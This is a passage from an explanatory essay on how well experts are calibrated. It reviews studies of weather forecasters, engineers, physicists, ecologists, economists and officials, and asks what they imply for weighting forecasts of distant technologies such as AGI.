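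A high score can also overstate what a model can do. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. But Sarma and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions had been in its training data. They also point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left, so a forecaster who predicted the MMLU score perfectly would still have to judge the remaining fields.

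None of these collections allows a fair comparison of engineers, physicists and mathematicians. Armstrong and Sotala's database names the people who made predictions, so someone could look up their degrees. But every predicted date for human-level AI that had passed by 2012 was wrong, so the comparison would favor the profession that gave the latest dates. The tournament grouped its experts by the risks they studied, and Grace and colleagues survey people who publish on AI, whatever their original field.

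The closest thing to a test of forecasts by profession compares economists with machine-learning researchers. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced programmers, deciding at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The economists predicted that the tools would cut the time a task took by 39%, the machine-learning researchers predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools, but the programmers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up by 20%.

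## What calibration studies show about confident experts

Technology forecasts take so long to resolve that hardly anyone has made enough of them for their accuracy to be judged. Calibration researchers avoid the wait by asking professionals questions whose answers the researchers already know or can check within days or months. They then compare the professionals' stated confidence with how often they are right. This shows whether professionals are as accurate as they expect to be, and whether the more confident of two experts is more likely to be right. These are separate questions, because a profession could be overconfident as a whole while its most confident members were still its most accurate.

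### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has included rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler described the results of these forecasts and of experiments with temperature forecasts, and concluded that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities.

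Forecasting temperature is more like forecasting a technology date than forecasting rain is, because the forecaster has to give a range. In an earlier experiment at the service's Denver office, Murphy and Winkler asked four experienced forecasters for ranges for the day's highest or lowest temperature. They compared two methods. A forecaster could fix the probability and choose how wide the range had to be, or fix the width and estimate how likely the temperature was to fall inside it.

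A review of calibration research up to 1980, written for the US Office of Naval Research and excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), also found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and typically had several years' experience of giving probabilities. Moore and colleagues put the average Brier score of forecasters' next-day rain forecasts at 0.13. That is good, though someone who said 20% every day in a place where it rains one day in five would score 0.16.

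### Ranges from engineers, physicists and ecologists

Other professionals have done much worse. In 1976 the engineers Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported on seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, who had predicted how much higher a test embankment on soft clay could go before the ground gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

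If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors unrelated, the probability of all seven missing would have been 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. But their errors were probably related, since all seven were judging the same clay and one unusual feature of the site could have made all their estimates wrong. That makes the result closer to one bad miss than to seven. The task was also unusual for engineers, who design embankments not to fail and seldom find out how much more load they could have carried.

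In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later, far more precise ones. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted figure today is 299,792.458, so he was off by about four times his stated error. If the 4 was a standard deviation, the chance of a miss that large was less than 1 in 20,000. If it was a "probable error", a range that physicists of the time often used and that should contain the true value half the time, the chance was about 1 in 180.

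Several measurements in the years before 1941 had clustered around the same low value, which made that value look more reliable than it was. Forecasters and physicists measuring a constant both have to judge how wrong they might be for reasons they don't know about. A physicist can work out random error by repeating the measurement, but she has to guess how much error an unnoticed flaw in the apparatus might cause.

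McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*, showed ecologists in four subfields the introduction and methods of papers that journals had accepted but not yet published, and asked them to predict the results. For each number, the ecologists gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. Their 80% ranges contained the result only 49–65% of the time. Students took part in one of the four exercises and were almost perfectly calibrated, with 80% ranges that contained the result 76% of the time. The experts' best guesses were still more accurate on average, although the best students beat the worst experts.

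People who know more can have a worse hit rate because the hit rate depends on the width of the range as well as the quality of the guess. Suppose a student's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If her ranges extend 12 either side of her guesses, they will contain the true value 77% of the time. An expert whose errors have a standard deviation of only 7, but whose ranges extend just 5 either side, will capture it 52% of the time. If he had extended his ranges 9 either side, they would have been calibrated and still narrower than hers. By the same arithmetic, the ecologists' ranges should have been about 1.4 to 1.9 times as wide.

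In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, to give ranges as answers to questions about both the IT industry and the university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain the right answer more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

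### Economists and national security officials

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks economists to spread their probability over several ranges for next year's growth, such as 1–2% or 2–3%. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* analyzed 16,559 of these forecasts made since 1968, according to the Irish Times article *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). On average, the economists were 53% sure that they had picked the right range, but they were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time. A 23% hit rate may be respectable when there are many narrow ranges to choose from, but the economists' confidence was too high. They were too sure in both directions, rather than consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

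Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed got a more mixed result from the same survey, in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). Using answers from 1982 to 2022, he estimated the variance that each economist's probabilities implied and calculated

(outcome − forecast)² ÷ stated variance

This ratio averages 1 for a calibrated forecaster. It averaged between 2 and 4 for the economists' forecasts one to two years ahead, so their ranges should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, 80% ranges this much too narrow contain the truth about 48–64% of the time, so the economists did about as badly as the ecologists.

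For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, and the economists were if anything too cautious. The pattern is clearest for growth. For inflation, the margins of error were so large that Del Negro couldn't rule out good calibration in long-range forecasts. He also had to fit a curve to each economist's answers, and he found that the choice of curve makes a big difference. This is one reason his result is hard to reconcile with the Irish Times figures.

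The largest of these samples is in Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, which collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Those 90% estimates have a Brier score of about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Nearly all the participants (96%) would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain. Friedman found about the same overconfidence in members of the public who took identical surveys online.

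Their bias was similar for statements about the present and the future, and for answers in numbers and in words. But these were quick, intuitive answers to a questionnaire. At work, an official might spend weeks on a judgement and have to defend it to colleagues.

### What fast feedback does

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. Rain is easy to define, the same question comes up every day, and the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Someone who says 80% but is right only 60% of the time needs about 36 results to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the overconfidence at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A weather forecaster might collect those within a few months, but a person who made one ten-year technology forecast every year would have to wait 45 years.

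The geotechnical engineers and the ecologists got no such practice. Friedman says every group of officials he tested told him this kind of feedback was new to them. He also says US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their own accuracy for fear of exposing analysts to criticism.

Even brief training seems to help. Friedman found that two minutes of it significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. Moore and colleagues analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The organisers chose at random who would get an hour's training in probability and who would work in a team.

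| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered the volunteers' confidence, and teamwork mostly raised their accuracy. Overall, they were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, an overconfidence of 2.1 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 3%. In the last week before each question closed, their average Brier score was 0.14, close to the weather forecasters' 0.13.

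The volunteers saw their scores on a leaderboard throughout, and Moore and colleagues suspect that this feedback helped their calibration. They can't show it, because every volunteer got scores and there was no group without scores for comparison. The volunteers were also well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also learn the right answer regularly, but they remain overconfident. They may get too few results a year to learn much, and those results are related, because one recession can make several forecasts wrong at once. The kind of feedback weather forecasters get probably helps, but finding out what happened doesn't seem to be enough.

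### Why the results do not rank the professions

It would be easy to read these studies as a league table, with meteorologists at the top and engineers at the bottom.

| Group | Task | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament volunteers (Moore and colleagues) | political and economic events, mostly within a year | 65% | 63% |
| Students (McBride and colleagues) | results of unpublished studies | 80% | 76% |
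| Ecologists (McBride and colleagues) | results of unpublished studies | 80% | 49–65% |
| Officials (Friedman) | statements about world affairs | 90% | 58% |
| Economists (The Irish Times) | which range an economic figure will fall in | 53% | 23% |
| Geotechnical engineers (Hynes and Vanmarcke) | the height at which one embankment fails | 50% | 0 of 7 |

But every group except the students and ecologists did a different task, and the task has a large effect on calibration. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, partly because they're more likely to be wrong. If meteorologists had predicted the embankment and engineers had predicted tomorrow's rain, the order could well have been reversed.

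Calibration can vary even within one profession. Friedman's officials were far too sure, but he cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit, in which the analysts were underconfident. The Canadian forecasts came from the analysts' real work, while the officials were answering a survey. Anyone who had seen only one of these studies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about national security professionals.

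Comparing experts fairly requires asking them the same questions. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey that did this. In late 2005, before a meeting on bird flu, organisers asked experts in public health and experts in technology for the probability that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. The technology experts generally gave higher probabilities, and by late 2008 the virus had not started to spread that way. This outcome favours the public health experts, but it is only one event, and it was in their field.

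McKenzie and colleagues avoided the second problem by having each group answer questions on its own subject and on the other group's. Nobody seems to have done this with engineers, physicists and mathematicians. Mathematicians aren't a separate group in any of these studies, so the results don't show how well calibrated mathematicians are.

### Whether the surer expert is the better one

Experts are overconfident on average, but for a listener choosing between them, it matters more whether the more confident ones are more accurate. "Confident" here means giving high probabilities or narrow ranges, not early dates.

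Confidence does help predict accuracy when one person answers many questions. In the tournament, forecasts that people were surer of generally came true more often, up to a point. Those made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. Complete certainty was especially unreliable early on, when there was more time for things to change before a question closed. As a question neared its close, people's confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

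The volunteers rated their own expertise on each question, and Moore and colleagues found that these ratings had little to do with accuracy or calibration. In the second year the volunteers placed themselves at 2.44 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, below the 3 that an accurate group would have averaged, yet they still overestimated how often they would be right. So an expert who is modest about her standing among her colleagues may still give ranges that are too narrow. McBride and colleagues found that the ecologists' performance had no consistent link to years of experience, publications or self-rated expertise.

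In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would perform on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to the results.

The clearest test of narrow ranges comes from the economists. In Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro fits the equation

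log |error| = a + β × log(stated standard deviation)

If β is 1, an economist whose ranges are half as wide as a colleague's makes errors half as large, and the listener should follow her. If β is 0, the width of her ranges doesn't predict her accuracy. For growth forecasts up to three quarters ahead, the estimates were consistent with 1, so confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Beyond five quarters they were small and consistent with 0, even among economists forecasting at the same moment, so confidence was almost useless as a guide. For long-range inflation forecasts, β was between 0.2 and 0.5, which means that ranges half as wide went with errors only about 13–29% smaller.

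A panel of stock-market forecasters run by the German research institute ZEW gave a less favourable result. Deaves, Lei and Schröder found in *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance* that weak forecasters tended to be overconfident and to make extreme forecasts. In the American survey, more experienced economists were right more often, but they were also surer of themselves, so they were no less overconfident.

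For his long study *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. According to Moore and colleagues, these experts were 12 percentage points overconfident on average. They were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes outside their fields. Specialists were no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field.

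Tetlock also divided the experts by how they reasoned. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea, were more confident and less accurate than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions. The hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own specialties, which is the kind of forecast people ask specialists for about a technology. Tetlock's experts had no training in probability and no quick feedback, which may explain why they did so much worse than the tournament volunteers. They also forecast politics, so the results may not apply to an engineer predicting when a reactor will be ready.

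In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat studied when it helps to follow the more confident of two people. Participants answered two-choice questions alone, some about what they saw and some about general knowledge, and said how sure they were. Koriat then paired them without having them confer and, for each question, took the more confident person's answer. These answers were usually more accurate than those of the better member of the pair. But on questions that most people got wrong, this method did worse than relying on one person, and choosing the less confident answer worked better.

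Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in common answers, because whatever makes an answer attractive to most people also makes each of them feel sure of it. If most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the surer of two strangers will probably say Sydney, and the hesitant one may be thinking of Canberra, the correct answer. Koriat's questions were much simpler than technology forecasts, and his participants weren't professionals, but the explanation would apply to any field whose members share a mistaken assumption. The measurements that agreed on the wrong speed of light look like such a case, but nobody can tell beforehand which questions most experts have got wrong.

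### Right more often, with a worse score

An expert can be the more accurate of two in one sense and the less accurate in another. Suppose one expert always says 90% and is right 70% of the time. Another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The confident expert is right more often but has a slightly worse score, because the penalty for being 90% sure and wrong is so large. He is the better guide to which way to bet, but a listener who uses his stated probabilities to decide how much to bet could lose heavily. Suppose a project costs $80 million and pays $100 million if it works. At his forecast of 90%, it appears to gain $10 million on average, but at the true rate of 70% it loses $10 million on average. A forecast of 60% would have implied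 an average loss of $20 million, and she would have turned the project down.

A listener who knows both experts' records can treat every "90%" from the first expert as 70%, which lowers his score to 0.21, clearly better than the hesitant expert's 0.24. His overconfidence does no harm once she can correct for it, so the hesitant expert is preferable only when there's no record to go by.

It takes far fewer forecasts to find out that an expert is overconfident than to find out which of two experts is more accurate. About 24 past forecasts give a good chance of telling whether an expert is right 70% or 90% of the time. Showing that one expert is right more often than another can take about 360 forecasts from each.

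### Weighting experts by tested performance

Since confidence and reputation are poor guides, a listener might test the experts instead, but this makes sense only if the differences between them last. In *A Study of Expert Overconfidence*, Shi-Woei Lin and Vicki Bier (2008) examined about 5,000 ranges from earlier studies, each given by an expert who was supposed to be 90% sure it contained the true value. They found that the degree of overconfidence varied between experts as well as between studies and questions. Some of that variation could be luck.

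Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether differences in performance between experts on the same panel were due to chance. They used 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields, and compared the real panels with panels made by randomly swapping answers among each panel's members. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones, and the probabilities of such large differences arising by chance were between one in a million and one in a trillion. This shows that some experts were reliably better than others across the questions in one study, but not that the same experts would still be better ten years later.

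Their weighting method, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, begins with these test questions. An expert gives a median and a 90% range for each one. The researchers then score how plausible her pattern of hits and misses would be if she were calibrated, and how narrow her ranges are. They multiply the two scores to get her weight on the question they want answered. A confident expert gains extra influence only if her hit rate justifies her narrow ranges.

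To test whether the weights worked on new questions, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of each panel's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. The weighted combination beat an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about twice in ten million tries. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration got slightly worse. Weighting helped most when a panel had one outstanding expert who received all the weight.

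Weighting experts by their test performance improves single best guesses less than Cooke and colleagues report. They write that it cuts the error by 65% compared with simply averaging the experts' medians, but they calculated that the simple average had errors 1.65 times as large, which makes the cut 39%. Giving experts equal weight, but averaging their whole distributions instead of their medians, already cut the error by about 32%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were and using the answers, and testing them cut the remaining error by roughly 12%.

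A panel of 48 experts on food poisoning shows why experts' ranges matter. The panel estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533 because some very high guesses pulled the average up, but both distributions that combined the experts' ranges had medians close to 200.

A related mistake is to average the ends of people's ranges. If an engineer is 90% sure that a technology is 8 to 12 years away, and a mathematician is 90% sure that it is 40 to 60 years away, averaging the ends gives 24 to 36 years, which both of them consider very unlikely. It is better to put half of the probability near each expert's range, which gives a wide distribution that reflects their disagreement.

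### From quick questions to distant dates

Anyone who weights experts' predictions of when fusion power or AGI will arrive has to test those experts on questions that can be resolved soon. The method therefore assumes that calibration on those questions carries over to a single event decades away.

There are reasons to think that calibration on questions that can be checked soon carries over to long-range forecasts. Turning doubt into a range is partly a general skill, and people who do it badly on one subject seem to do it badly on others. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident about present facts as about the future. In the tournament, one hour of general training reduced overconfidence for a whole forecasting year, on questions from elections to nuclear tests. If an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time on questions in her own field, it would be surprising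 if her range for 2060 were any better. A listener might at least widen her range. Suppose she gives a median of 20 years and an 80% range of 10 to 40. If her ranges are too narrow by a factor of about 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, like those of a typical ecologist in the study by McBride and colleagues, the corrected range is about 7 to 61 years.

Good calibration on one kind of forecast doesn't always carry over to another. The economists were slightly too cautious a few months ahead and much too confident more than a year ahead, so a test on next quarter's figures would not have revealed their overconfidence about next year's. Because the same people made both sets of forecasts, their calibration depended on the task as well as on them. Tetlock's experts also did worse at longer range. Moore and colleagues describe two older experiments in which many hours of practice improved calibration,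 but the benefits faded and barely extended beyond the kind of question people had practised.

Short-term and long-term forecasts also require different knowledge. For a question that closes in three months, it is usually reasonable to start by assuming that nothing will change, and a person can become well calibrated by learning how often that assumption fails. Forecasters have no similar starting point for a machine that may need an idea nobody has had. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on risks decades away, so picking the most accurate participants did little to settle their disagreement about those risks.

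Failing a quick test is more informative than passing one, so these arguments don't cancel out. An expert who is badly overconfident even with past cases and recent news to guide her is unlikely to improve without them, while one who is well calibrated may owe that to the same help, which a distant question doesn't offer. A test is therefore much better grounds for distrusting an expert's narrow ranges than for trusting them.

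Direct tests are scarce because researchers have to collect forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. The closest is a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, who scored political forecasts from 1988 and 1997 after up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. A field's short-range record may therefore help predict the accuracy of its long-range forecasts, but this evidence compares subjects, not people. To find out whether people who are well calibrated at short range remain so at long range, researchers would have to score the same people on both kinds of question, with enough distant events to calculate a hit rate. The nuclear questions are also easier than most technology forecasts,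 because a country that set out to build a bomb after 1988 was repeating something others had already done.
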